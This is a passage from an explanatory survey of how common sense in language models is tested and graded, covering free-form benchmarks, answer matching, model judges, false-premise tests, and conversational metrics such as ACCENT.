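Other free-form tasks put fewer limits on what the model writes. In one part of ComVE, the model has to explain why a statement such as "He drinks apple" goes against common sense. In abductive tasks, it describes an event that would explain how one situation led to another, and in story completion, it writes a missing part of a short story. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained on their improved CommonGen sentences also did better at abductive reasoning and story completion. This suggests that some of the skill transfers between tasks, at least in small models.

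Letting a model write its own answer makes scoring harder, because two good explanations may share hardly any words. A model can also get by more easily with empty answers. If it has to explain why someone can't drink an apple, "people can't drink apples" is true but only repeats the problem, while "an apple is solid" gives a reason. Similarly, if it has to finish a story, an ending in which everyone goes home happy would fit thousands of different stories.

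### Shortcuts that remain without options

Asking a model to write its answer removes some shortcuts. The model can't look for the odd one out among the options or favour the letter A, and blind guessing scores close to zero. But a model can still produce an acceptable answer without working out the situation.

A model can include all the required words by relying on stock phrases. Lin and colleagues found that ConstLeven tended to string frequent patterns together into nonsense that contained every word. Better models also seem to reuse certain scenes. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) gave 36 models sets of four CommonGen words in all 24 possible orders and told them to keep to each order. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, covered 99% of the words but used all four in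 the right order only about 74% of the time. Models often wrote the same sentence for different orders.

That result could also reflect trouble with following instructions, and some word orders would make it hard for anyone to write a natural sentence. A model can repeat itself and still write sensible sentences. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the sentences that Gemma 3 27B wrote for the same words overlapped far more than those of Llama 3.1 8B (73 versus 27 out of 100 on a version of BLEU), but the judge rated Gemma's sentences better. Still, a good stock sentence is weak evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar scene.

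Safe generic answers are harder to deal with. The sentence "The teacher wrote 'cow', 'horse', 'lasso' and 'ride' on the board" uses every word and describes an ordinary scene, but the writer needs to know nothing about cowboys. The same frame would work for almost any set of words. A judge who checked only for coverage and plausibility would have to accept it. SPICE would give it a low score because no crowd worker wrote anything like it, but for the same reason SPICE also penalises original scenes that do show understanding.

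Models can also rely on what people write about most often. If a question mentions toast, "butter" is a good guess because the two words often appear together. As with word association in Winograd schemas, the link reflects real everyday knowledge, but using it takes no reasoning about the question. Relying on how often things are mentioned can also mislead a model, because people seldom write about what everyone knows. Boratko and colleagues give this explanation for failures such as GPT-2's on a question about things people often replace. Even after training on ProtoQA, it failed to give the most popular human answer, light bulbs.

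The best evidence of shortcuts in written answers comes from changing either the questions or the training data. In *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 and BART on different parts of ProtoQA. The scores of fully retrained models fell sharply when the answers to the training questions shared no words with those to the development questions. The models did as well as with all the data when they were trained on a set of about the same size, made up of the questions most similar to the development questions. Much of their success therefore depended on having seen the answers before.

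One model learned "cauliflower" from a training question about vegetables that people like to steam. It gave the same answer when asked for a vegetable as large as a person's head. The answer is right, but nothing suggests that the model considered the size of a cauliflower. A grader who saw only that answer would have no reason to withhold credit.

Ma and colleagues also reworded 30 questions slightly so that the correct answers changed, much as they do between the two versions of a Winograd schema. BART repeated 44.7% of its old answers, and the share of its answers that people judged correct fell from 54.8% to 42.3%. Part of that fall was expected, because the researchers had chosen questions that the models already got at least partly right, and they thought the new questions were harder. The repeated answers are better evidence than the fall that BART's output depended too little on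 the wording.

CommonGen seems less open to this kind of reuse. When Ma and colleagues trained BART on word sets that had little in common with the development sets, its SPICE score was 30.7, compared with 32.3 after training on a random selection of the same size. They suggest that the given words already supply much of the sentence, so the model has less need to recall old answers and perhaps less need to reason. These models were from 2019 and had trained on the benchmarks themselves. The results don't show whether current models recycle answers from their much larger training text, but the same method would test this by changing one detail of the question and checking whether the answer changes with it.

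## Who marks a free-form answer

The strongest objection to free-form tests of common sense is that someone has to decide whether each answer is right, and that decision may be less reliable than the multiple-choice score it replaces. Marking essays poses the same problem. Chandak and colleagues recount that the American educator Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick, objective alternative.

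Some researchers have kept multiple choice for this reason. In 2021, Li and colleagues tested a language model on four multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks. They knew of the free-text benchmarks CommonGen and ProtoQA, but chose multiple choice because accuracy was more reliable than the automatic metrics for free text. They added that human ratings were expensive and imperfect.

The marker can be a program that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, a person, a model that judges the answer without a reference, or an answer matcher, which is a model that checks whether the answer means the same as the reference.

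### Counting shared words

A word-overlap metric needs at least one reference answer. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer the same score, but as with CommonGen, it can give a bad answer a high score and a good answer a low one. Suppose the question is what Nadia should do about a kitchen sink that won't drain, and the reference answer is "Use a plunger to clear the drain." The answer "Use a plunger to block the drain" contains six of the reference's seven words, while "Plunge it until the water goes down" contains only one.

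Comparing embeddings instead of words helps with paraphrases, but embeddings also reflect style. *The One-Word Census*, a 2026 comparison of 105 language models, used prompts such as "Name a tree". In a pilot that measured how far apart the models' free-form answers were, ernie-4.5 seemed to give the most unusual answers, mostly because of its wordiness and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, its choices were more conventional than those of most models. The pilot measured variety, not correctness, but style could also skew the scores of a grader based on the same distances.

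### Human raters

People can recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated, but paying them to rate answers is expensive. For *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 3,000 ratings of answers to SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA questions. At that rate, five ratings for each of the 1,954 questions in SocialIQA's validation set would cost about $3,300 for every model tested, whereas an answer key can be reused for free.

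Raters also disagree, and some of their agreement is luck. Scott's pi corrects for this:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Scott's pi (π) measures agreement between two graders after correcting for chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If one grader passes 70 of 100 answers, another passes 50, and they agree on 76, their average pass rate is 0.6, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and π = (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The correction matters because a grader who passes everything is right 70% of the time if 70% of the answers are right, but has a π of about −0.18 when compared with the correct marks.

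Cohen's kappa is a similar measure that estimates chance agreement slightly differently. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of about 0.80 between people judging the accuracy of answers. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), eight student researchers rated the plausibility of everyday events on a four-level scale, and their average kappa was 0.53. The tasks differ in several ways, so the comparison is rough, but it would make sense for people to agree less about plausibility than about correctness.

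Ratings can also depend on the arguments shown with an answer. Palta and colleagues had people rate answers to benchmark questions alongside arguments written by GPT-4o. The arguments pointed out circumstances that might apply but added no facts about the situation. On SocialIQA, an argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating from about 2.3 to 2.8 out of 5, and an argument against the answer marked correct lowered its average rating from about 4.1 to 2.7. A free-form reply often includes its own justification, so a rater may rate a weak answer too highly because its justification is persuasive.

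### Model judges

A model judge needs only the question and the answer, and can mark thousands of replies quickly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt, position bias and knowledge bias among the known errors of such judges. In tests of common sense, the judge also needs the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, if the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash, a judge that misses that the car has to be there will accept "walk".

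*STRIVE* provides some of the most relevant recent evidence, although its judges rated described events rather than answers to questions. The four sentences in each set differed only in who performed the action. For example, a goalkeeper, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina might catch a ball by hand on a football pitch. Judges rated each event on a scale from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human raters as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.53 in both cases. Of the six models tested, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the researchers' standard for replacing a human rater.

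That standard is less demanding where people disagree with each other. Even the best judge put only 57% of the somewhat implausible events, such as the hockey player's catch, in the right category, and people also disagreed most about these events. A commonsense test most needs to mark answers like these well, because almost any grader can reject the ballerina example.

Model judges also tend to be too lenient. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, had a model recommend the next step in 40 real medical cases and explain its reasoning. Physicians then labelled 305 statements from the explanations. Model judges caught only 4% to 41% of the statements the physicians marked as wrong, inconclusive or partly true. This standard was strict, and medicine takes expertise that everyday questions don't, but Chandak and colleagues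 found the same tendency on academic questions, where more than 80% of the errors made by two strong judges were wrong answers marked as correct.

A judge's agreement with people can depend on which people are rating, though studies often cite such agreement to defend a judge. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used models to score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had already rated. The largest judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't rating at random. The two groups followed different procedures, and the experts saw each other's first-round scores before rating again, so expertise may not explain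 the whole difference.

A researcher can reasonably side with the experts on summaries, but this is harder to justify for common sense, which ordinary people are supposed to share. If trained annotators and ordinary raters disagreed about everyday answers, a judge could agree closely with one group and hardly at all with the other.

Using several judges does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three model judges agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but their scores followed a different pattern from the annotators' scores. The judges still ranked the three experimental conditions in the same order as the annotators, so a judge whose individual marks are unreliable may be good enough for comparing conditions.

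### Answer matching

Giving the grader a reference answer makes its job much easier, since it no longer has to know the answer itself. The procedure that Chandak and colleagues recommend is as follows:

1. Take a question that is specific enough to answer without options and has one right answer.
2. Give the model only the question and have it write an answer.
3. Give a second model the question, the written answer and the reference answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same.
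4. Report the share of answers that match.

They first tested this on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They treated the program's grades for Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and used Scott's pi to measure how well other scoring methods agreed with those grades.

| Way of scoring | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Most probable option, with only the question shown | 0.07 |
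| Multiple choice, with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, with no reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

Without the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, did much worse as a judge than a matcher with 1.7 billion. Its score rose from 0.72 to 0.98 when it had the reference, so the reference mattered far more than model size.

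The 0.26 for multiple choice means that choosing the right option was weak evidence that the model could answer the same question without options. It doesn't mean that the multiple-choice marking was unreliable, because a matcher marks the answer that the model wrote, while the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt with the options in view. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right only when it could see the options. Since it got about 52% of the questions right without them, these figures imply a multiple-choice score of roughly 76%.

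No program can reliably check answers in ordinary prose, so two of the researchers each marked about 800 responses from four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response. They kept only the questions that both judged to be specific and to have a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. Even a model with 4 billion parameters, when comparing responses with a reference answer, agreed with a human marker almost as well as the two people agreed with each other. Models that judged responses without a reference answer agreed less well with the human markers, and multiple choice agreed least.

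The human markers also compared each response with the reference answer, so the results show that models can make this comparison about as well as people can. They do not show that the reference answers are right, because an error in a reference answer would mislead both the models and the human markers.

The scoring method also changed the models' rankings. Among 17 models, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their answers. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that moved up benefited from their makers' focus on chat. Replacing one matcher with another did not significantly change the rankings.

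All of this evidence comes from questions with one specific answer. The filtering favoured science and mathematics and removed many of MMLU-Pro's questions in law, psychology and history. Everyday questions about what people want, feel or should do next are probably more like the questions that were removed.

### Matchers that fail

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results with some matchers. Five models served as matchers, marking answers to TriviaQA, a trivia test that lists many acceptable forms of each answer. For one set of answers, comparing the text with this list gave a score of 55%. Three matchers gave scores between 47% and 50%, but the other two gave 3% and 94%.

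People then checked 100 answers marked by the strictest matcher, Qwen3-32B. It had rejected 43 of the 51 answers that people accepted. Its marks matched theirs on 57 of the 100, but its Scott's pi works out at about −0.03, no better than chance. In another sample of 100, the most lenient matcher, an 8-billion-parameter model, passed 64 of the 70 wrong answers.

Jo and colleagues attribute these results to model bias. Two smaller models from the same family as Qwen3-32B gave reasonable scores with the same instructions, so it probably didn't fail for lack of ability. The prompt may not have suited it, or the program may have misread its verdicts. Either way, good results with one matcher don't show that another will work, so researchers need to check each combination of model and prompt against human marks.

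A matcher may also ignore a reference answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 models to mark by the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy dropped from 99% to 77% when the replacement was plausible, and to 50% when it was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5 lost less than three points on all four datasets tested, so the problem may be much smaller in newer models.

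This could matter for common sense because some reference answers are right only in a particular place. A matcher might reject a correct answer about local table manners, even though the answer agrees with the reference, because another custom was more common in the matcher's training text. But when the reference answer is wrong, a matcher that ignores it may mark more accurately than one that follows it.

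Deliberate gaming seems to be a smaller problem. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* that padded, vague or contradictory answers generally scored no better than plain ones.

### Questions with several good answers

The question about Nadia's sink shows where a single reference answer fails. Suppose a longer list of reference answers adds cleaning the trap (the bend in the pipe under the sink) and calling a plumber. With a rubric, a set of marking instructions, a grader might instead accept any specific action that would probably clear the blockage without damaging the sink. The table shows how a careful grader would mark five invented answers.

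| Answer | Reference words included | Matches "use a plunger" | Matches the list | Passes the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunge it until the water goes down | 1 of 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use a plunger to block the drain | 6 of 7 | No | No | No |
| Unscrew the trap underneath and clean it out | 1 of 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hook the food out with a bent coat hanger | 2 of 7 | No | No | Yes |
| Get the blockage out | 1 of 7 | No | No | No |

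If a question asks how to clear a blocked drain and the only reference answer is a plunger, even a perfect matcher will reject two other sensible answers, cleaning out the trap and using a coat hanger. The score then partly measures whether the model gives the same solution as the question writer. A longer list of reference answers would cover the trap but not the coat hanger. Asking which tool with a rubber cup clears drains would leave only one right answer, but it would test vocabulary rather than problem solving.

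The rubric accepts the coat hanger, but the grader now has to judge whether a coat hanger would work, so the marking again depends on a model's judgment, though with better instructions. For some questions this is an advantage. Anyone can see that a sofa is too big for a shoebox, and knowing that the reference answer was "bicycle" doesn't help. Chandak and colleagues make a similar point about tasks with many valid outputs, where checking an answer directly can be easier than matching it to a reference.

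Examples of marked answers can make a rubric more precise. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied how to grade the relevance of search results. Written guidelines left the boundaries between grades unclear, and the automatic graders tended to mark too high. Adding 16 human-graded results for each topic improved agreement with human graders and removed most of this leniency. More than half of the improvement came from the first four examples, one for each grade. For the sink, an example might show whether calling a plumber counts as a specific action. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, has a separate rubric for each question, but its builders still check the judge against human experts because a rubric can't guarantee agreement.

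### The case for keeping option scoring

Log-likelihood scoring is deterministic, which is one reason Gevers and Daelemans kept it. Anyone with the same model, questions and scoring formula should get almost exactly the same result years later. A judge model available only through a company's servers may change or disappear.

Chandak and colleagues reply that small open-weight models now work well as matchers, so researchers can keep a copy and run it at temperature zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its output. They also found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across their 17 models, because models wrote longer replies when they could see the options. The models often solved the problem first and, if no option matched their answer, tried again or went through the options one by one. Multiple choice scored by log-likelihood is still cheaper, because the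 model doesn't have to write anything.

The main drawback of log-likelihood scoring is that the model can't reason before it answers. This may help explain why the method's Scott's pi on MATH was only 0.07. The problem could be smaller on everyday questions that need little reasoning, but Chandak and colleagues didn't test any.

Deterministic scoring also depends on the researcher's choices. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt and scoring formula shifted scores by 16 points on PIQA, almost as much as on HellaSwag, but by only 2 points on WinoGrande. Having the model write the letter of its answer creates a similar problem. In Jo and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B scored 15% on MMLU-Pro under one rule for finding the chosen letter in its replies and 72% under another.

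If researchers publish a model's written answers, anyone who doubts the grader can have a different model or people mark them again. This is not possible with log-likelihood scoring, because the model does not write an answer.

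## Testing common sense in conversation

A test question identifies the issue a model has to consider. "Can someone with a peanut allergy eat peanut satay?" is easy because it already connects the allergy with the dish. Suppose instead that Ravi mentions to a chatbot that his colleague Ana is allergic to peanuts. Ten messages later he writes, "I'm making peanut satay for Ana's birthday lunch. I can't wait for her to try it." He hasn't asked a question, so to reply well the chatbot has to remember the allergy, notice that it matters now, and either object or ask whether Ana will be eating something else.

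### Common ground

Once Ravi has mentioned the allergy, it is part of what philosophers and linguists call common ground. Paul Grice used the term in lectures in 1967 without defining it. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, explains it as the background information that people in a conversation take themselves to share. In the simplest case, everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows how this differs from just having the same information. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town, both know it, but it becomes common ground between them only if she writes to them together.

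People also add to common ground without announcing it. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Even if Bob didn't know she had a sister, he can accept it and carry on. Linguists call this accommodation. It has limits, since Bob would surely question Alice if she said her sister was arriving from the moon. Conversation therefore takes enough common sense to accept most of what other people take for granted and to question the rest. A test made up only of absurd remarks can't measure whether a model can do both, because a model that questioned everything would get full marks.

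### Questions about someone else's conversation

Some benchmarks show the model a dialogue without making it take part. *TIMEDIAL* (Qin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses about 1,100 everyday dialogues, each with a time expression blanked out and two right and two wrong ways to fill the gap. In one dialogue, a speaker with a meeting at three o'clock asks what time it is and is told not to worry. "Half past one" and "quarter to two" both fit, but "half past three" doesn't. The model had to rank both right answers above both wrong ones, which random guessing would achieve one time in six. People scored 97.8%, and the best model at the time, T5-Large, scored 74.8%.

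TimeDial is still multiple choice and has some of that format's faults. The annotators reused times from the dialogue as wrong answers where they could, and models often chose them. T5-Large also scored 66.7% when given only the line with the blank, so it kept about 86% of its above-chance accuracy without the rest of the conversation. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, object that it is unclear how far results on such tests carry over to real use. A model can also do well on TimeDial without generating a reply of its own.

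### Two chatbots and a fish that ate a cat

Richardson and Heck, whose survey criticised QA benchmarks, also tried out two chatbots from 2022, BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA. BlenderBot 3 replied sensibly when a user said that their cat had eaten their fish, but it didn't question the claim that the fish had eaten the cat. A person would probably have asked whether the user had mixed them up. BlenderBot 3 also sounded more impressed by a 10-mile run than by a 2-mile one, but it didn't question a user who claimed to have run 0.01 miles (about 16 metres), or 1,000 miles the day before.

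A larger version of BlenderBot 3 lost track of common ground. It correctly inferred that a user about to perform live might be nervous, but later asked how the show had gone yesterday, although the user had said it was tomorrow. LaMDA accepted a talking dog without comment. When told about a dog that painted to relieve stress, it replied that it hadn't known dogs could paint.

These results are now dated, and they come from a handful of examples that the researchers picked to expose failures. Richardson and Heck themselves call them preliminary. The LaMDA examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the model was playing a tennis ball that wanted to chat about dogs. Stalnaker notes that common ground can include a pretence that everyone recognises, so a talking dog would fit the pretence of a conversation with a tennis ball.

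### False premises in larger tests

Later tests used many more absurd or mistaken requests and many more models. *AbstentionBench*, from 2025, tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, for example because they contain a false premise or lack necessary information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason lowered their rate of abstention by 24% on average.

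BullshitBench v2, which the model-comparison platform Arena presents on its website, contains 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. A question in this style might be "How do I calibrate the digestive resonance of a database?" Three models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, raises some doubts but goes along with it, or treats it as valid. Across 88 model configurations, the share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%.

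| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |

The failure that Richardson and Heck described was still common in early 2026, but some models had largely overcome it, at least on this test. More reasoning didn't reliably help here either, and it made several model families worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive.

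The ranking has several weaknesses as a measure of common sense. The questions come from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, where many people with good common sense wouldn't recognise nonsense. All 100 questions are nonsensical, so a model that challenged every one would score 100%. The three judges agree only about 80% of the time. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top-ranked model, although a single judge is unlikely to explain its lead of more than 40 points over GPT-5.4. Ashita Orbis' blog post *BullshitBench v2* adds that the charts present the score as a detection rate, although the categories describe how the model behaved. A model may detect nonsense and still play along.

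Ordinary users also ask questions with false premises, usually without meaning to. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, half of them with a false premise. The models answered both kinds equally fluently, so a reader could not tell from the style of an answer that the question was flawed. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound helped only a little. Four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 at telling the two kinds apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound.

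*RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that rested on a flawed premise. On average, the models detected the flaw about half the time. Once they had detected it, most could say what was wrong and choose a suitable response, so the main difficulty was detecting the flaw.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Wu and colleagues gave models impossible requests, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain or paying with a photograph of banknotes. They recorded whether a model rejected the request, identified the problem but went ahead anyway, or never mentioned it.

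| Model | Rejected the request | Noticed but went ahead | Never raised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |

GLM-5.1 overlooked the problem slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.7 but rejected the request only half as often. Counting only rejections would make GLM-5.1 seem to have much less common sense, although the models differed mainly in what they did after noticing the problem. The test may exaggerate how often models notice a problem without rejecting the request, because this was one of the failures that qualified a request for inclusion.

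The car wash question produced the same behaviour on a small scale. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* also checked whether replies mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. With one of the long prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned this in 7 of 20 replies but recommended driving in only 2 of those 7. It recommended driving in another 4 replies without mentioning it. A test that scores only the final recommendation would count those 4 as successes.

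### Asking for clarification

People rarely reject an odd remark outright. They are more likely to ask what the speaker meant, which is one way they establish common ground. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) measures how common ground is established by labelling what the user and the model do in each message, such as following up, acknowledging or clarifying. According to earlier research described in *Is That Clear?* (2026), language models do this far less than people and tend to carry on as though common ground already existed.

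But counting clarifying questions would be a poor test of common sense. A chatbot that asked Ravi how spicy Ana likes her food would get credit even though it missed the allergy. *Is That Clear?* also warns that answering such questions may make users feel understood and less inclined to check the model's answer, even if it is wrong.

Conversation also lets people correct mistakes, which linguists call repair. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) studied repair in four-message conversations. In one of them, DeepSeek pointed out a problem, still gave a wrong answer, and corrected it only after the user queried it. After the first reply, each model in the study was unreliable in its own way. A single question can't reveal such differences, because a model that defends every wrong answer and one that abandons right answers under pressure may have the same accuracy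 on their first replies.

### Rating replies for common sense

Most of these tests plant a particular problem for the model to find, but researchers have also tried to measure the common sense in replies to ordinary conversation. Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation* that multiple-choice tests are artificial because nobody gives a model options in real life. They wanted dialogues in which the replies depend on everyday knowledge, and they got them in two ways.

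They began by filtering three existing dialogue collections with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that link one concept to another. A program listed the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each message, looked up what ConceptNet links them to, and kept the dialogue if a linked word appeared in the next message. For example, ConceptNet lists a specialist as a type of doctor, so a dialogue passes if one person says they need a doctor and the other asks whether they want a specialist. About 21,000 dialogues passed the filter.

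Crowd workers then wrote dialogues based on 5,000 everyday situations from SocialIQA, such as someone getting a raise for good work. For each situation, five workers each wrote a conversation of four to six messages between two friends, producing 25,000 new dialogues. Because each worker wrote both sides, neither friend could really misunderstand the other, so the dialogues probably contain few natural occasions to clarify anything.

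Only about 44% of the new dialogues passed the ConceptNet filter, compared with 53% to 73% of those in the existing collections. The researchers suspect that matching single words misses deeper inferences. The filter can also pass dialogues that contain no inference, because it checks only whether two words are related.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the data helped by training GPT-2 on six sets of dialogues and having each version reply to 300 conversations. Three workers rated each reply from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted common sense, and were told to give little weight to grammar and fluency. Versions trained on a single existing collection averaged between 4.6 and 5.0. Training on the filtered dialogues raised the average to 6.0, and adding the new dialogues that passed the filter raised it to 6.9. Replies written by people averaged 9.3.

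Because such ratings are expensive, the researchers also trained a small neural network to predict them from the following features:

- the number of ConceptNet links between the reply and the conversation so far, either direct or through one other concept
- the length of the reply
- scores from DialoGPT, a language model trained on conversations, for how plausible the reply is by itself and after the conversation

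The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.12 without DialoGPT's scores and 0.06 with those scores alone, so the two kinds of information complement each other. Even together, they are too weak to grade individual replies. This is unsurprising, since "the cat ate the fish" and "the fish ate the cat" contain the same concepts.

### How ACCENT scores a reply

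ACCENT, a metric by Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ACCENT*, is an attempt to check how events relate instead of counting related words. It relies on COMET, the model of everyday inferences that Choi used as her main example, and works as follows:

1. Take the reply and the message before it.
2. For each of 12 relations, such as what a person needs beforehand, how they feel afterwards or what might prevent an event, have a small language model look for two events that the text connects in that way. Both can come from the reply, or one can come from each message.
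3. Give COMET the first event and the relation, and have it write ten likely second events.
4. Compare the second event in the conversation with each of COMET's ten, using embeddings, and keep the highest similarity.
5. Average the results for all the pairs of events. If there are none, give the reply 0.5.

One chatbot's reply implied that a person who likes to paint needs an oxygen mask. The reply would score low because COMET would be more likely to generate "paintbrush", which has little in common with an oxygen mask. In another case, a user mentioned having an accident, and the chatbot called it "the most beautiful thing". ACCENT scored this reply 0.23, close to the 0.27 from human raters on the same scale.

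ACCENT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.30 with human ratings on 100 chatbot replies to conversations between people, and 0.22 on another 100 replies from conversations between people and chatbots. Zhou and colleagues' metric, retrained for the comparison, had correlations of 0.01 and 0.16 on the same two sets. Much of ACCENT's error comes from step 2, picking out the events, because the correlation on the first set rose to 0.42 when people did this by hand. Each human rater's scores had a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of the other raters' scores.

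ACCENT also ranked three chatbots in the same order as people did. This is weak evidence by itself, since a random ranking would match theirs one time in six.

ACCENT's default score of 0.5 is a problem for replies that make no specific claim. A sensible reply about training for a marathon scored only 0.61, so an empty one can score nearly as well. The researchers excluded merely polite replies and those shorter than five words from their main test set, so its results provide little evidence of how well ACCENT handles them.

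### Three replies to Ravi

Suppose three chatbots reply to Ravi's message about the satay.

- The oblivious reply is "Great choice! Toast the peanuts first and the sauce will taste even richer."
- The bland reply is "That sounds lovely. I hope she has a wonderful birthday!"
- The attentive reply is "You said Ana is allergic to peanuts. Will she be eating something else?"

The table shows how each criterion would probably treat them, judging by how it works. These are not measured scores.

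| Criterion | Oblivious | Bland | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet links to the conversation | Many | Few | Several |
| ACCENT | Fairly high | About 0.5 | High if it identifies the allergy as an obstacle |
| Rater who sees only the last four messages | High | Fairly high | Uncertain |
| Rater who sees the whole conversation | Very low | Low | High |
| Number of clarifying questions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
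| Whether the reply challenges the plan | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The oblivious reply could make Ana seriously ill, but it scores well on both automatic metrics. Toasting peanuts is a sensible step in making satay, and ACCENT takes its events only from the reply and the message before it, so it misses the allergy Ravi mentioned ten messages earlier. Human raters could make the same mistake. Ghazarian and colleagues limited the conversations in their main dataset to the last four messages, and a rater who saw only those would have no reason to object to the recipe. In a test of common ground, the grader needs to see everything the speakers have established.

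### Politeness, bland replies and simulated users

Critics of dialogue tests can object that a reply reflects much more than common sense. A chatbot that praises Ravi's plan may have missed the allergy, or its training may have made it less likely to contradict anyone. A grader may also prefer a reply because it sounds warm.

Clear grading rules can deal with part of this. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) has a rule for conversations in which the user insists on a false claim. A reply passes if it makes the truth clear, even if it is polite or mildly hedged, or if it asks a clarifying question without endorsing the claim. It fails if it drifts towards agreement or suggests that both sides may be right. Under a similar rule, "What a kind idea, but isn't Ana allergic?" would pass, while "A little satay might be fine for some people with allergies" would fail. A model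 judge still has to apply the rule, with the usual risks, but it has instructions to ignore politeness.

A rule like this can't show why a reply failed, but researchers can investigate by asking the model about the problem separately, as Wu and colleagues did. Researchers who want to know what the model understands should report the two results separately. A test meant to predict how safe the chatbot is should count the reply as a failure either way, because Ana is in the same danger whether the chatbot lacks information about peanut allergies or just fails to mention it.

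To catch models that object to everything, *RPCBench* includes 400 pairs of flawed and sound requests, similar to the paired scenarios of Li and colleagues. In the sound version of Ravi's request, Ana would be allergic to shellfish instead, and a chatbot that still questioned the peanut satay would lose marks.

Bland replies are harder to handle, because a chatbot that always said something like "That sounds lovely" would rarely contradict common sense. One solution is to write conversations in which staying silent about a problem counts as a failure, as it does with the allergy. Another is to continue the conversation until the chatbot has to commit itself, for example by having Ravi ask next, "Should I make her a double portion?"

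To continue the conversation, someone has to play Ravi. People are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model, which makes mistakes of its own. *ToolTurns* (2026) lists 11 kinds of error in simulated users' messages, including inventing facts, ignoring a direct question, and claiming to have received information that the assistant never gave. Suppose the simulated Ravi replies to the attentive chatbot with "Thanks for confirming that she can eat it." The chatbot's score then depends partly on how well it handles a misunderstanding that a real person would be unlikely to have.

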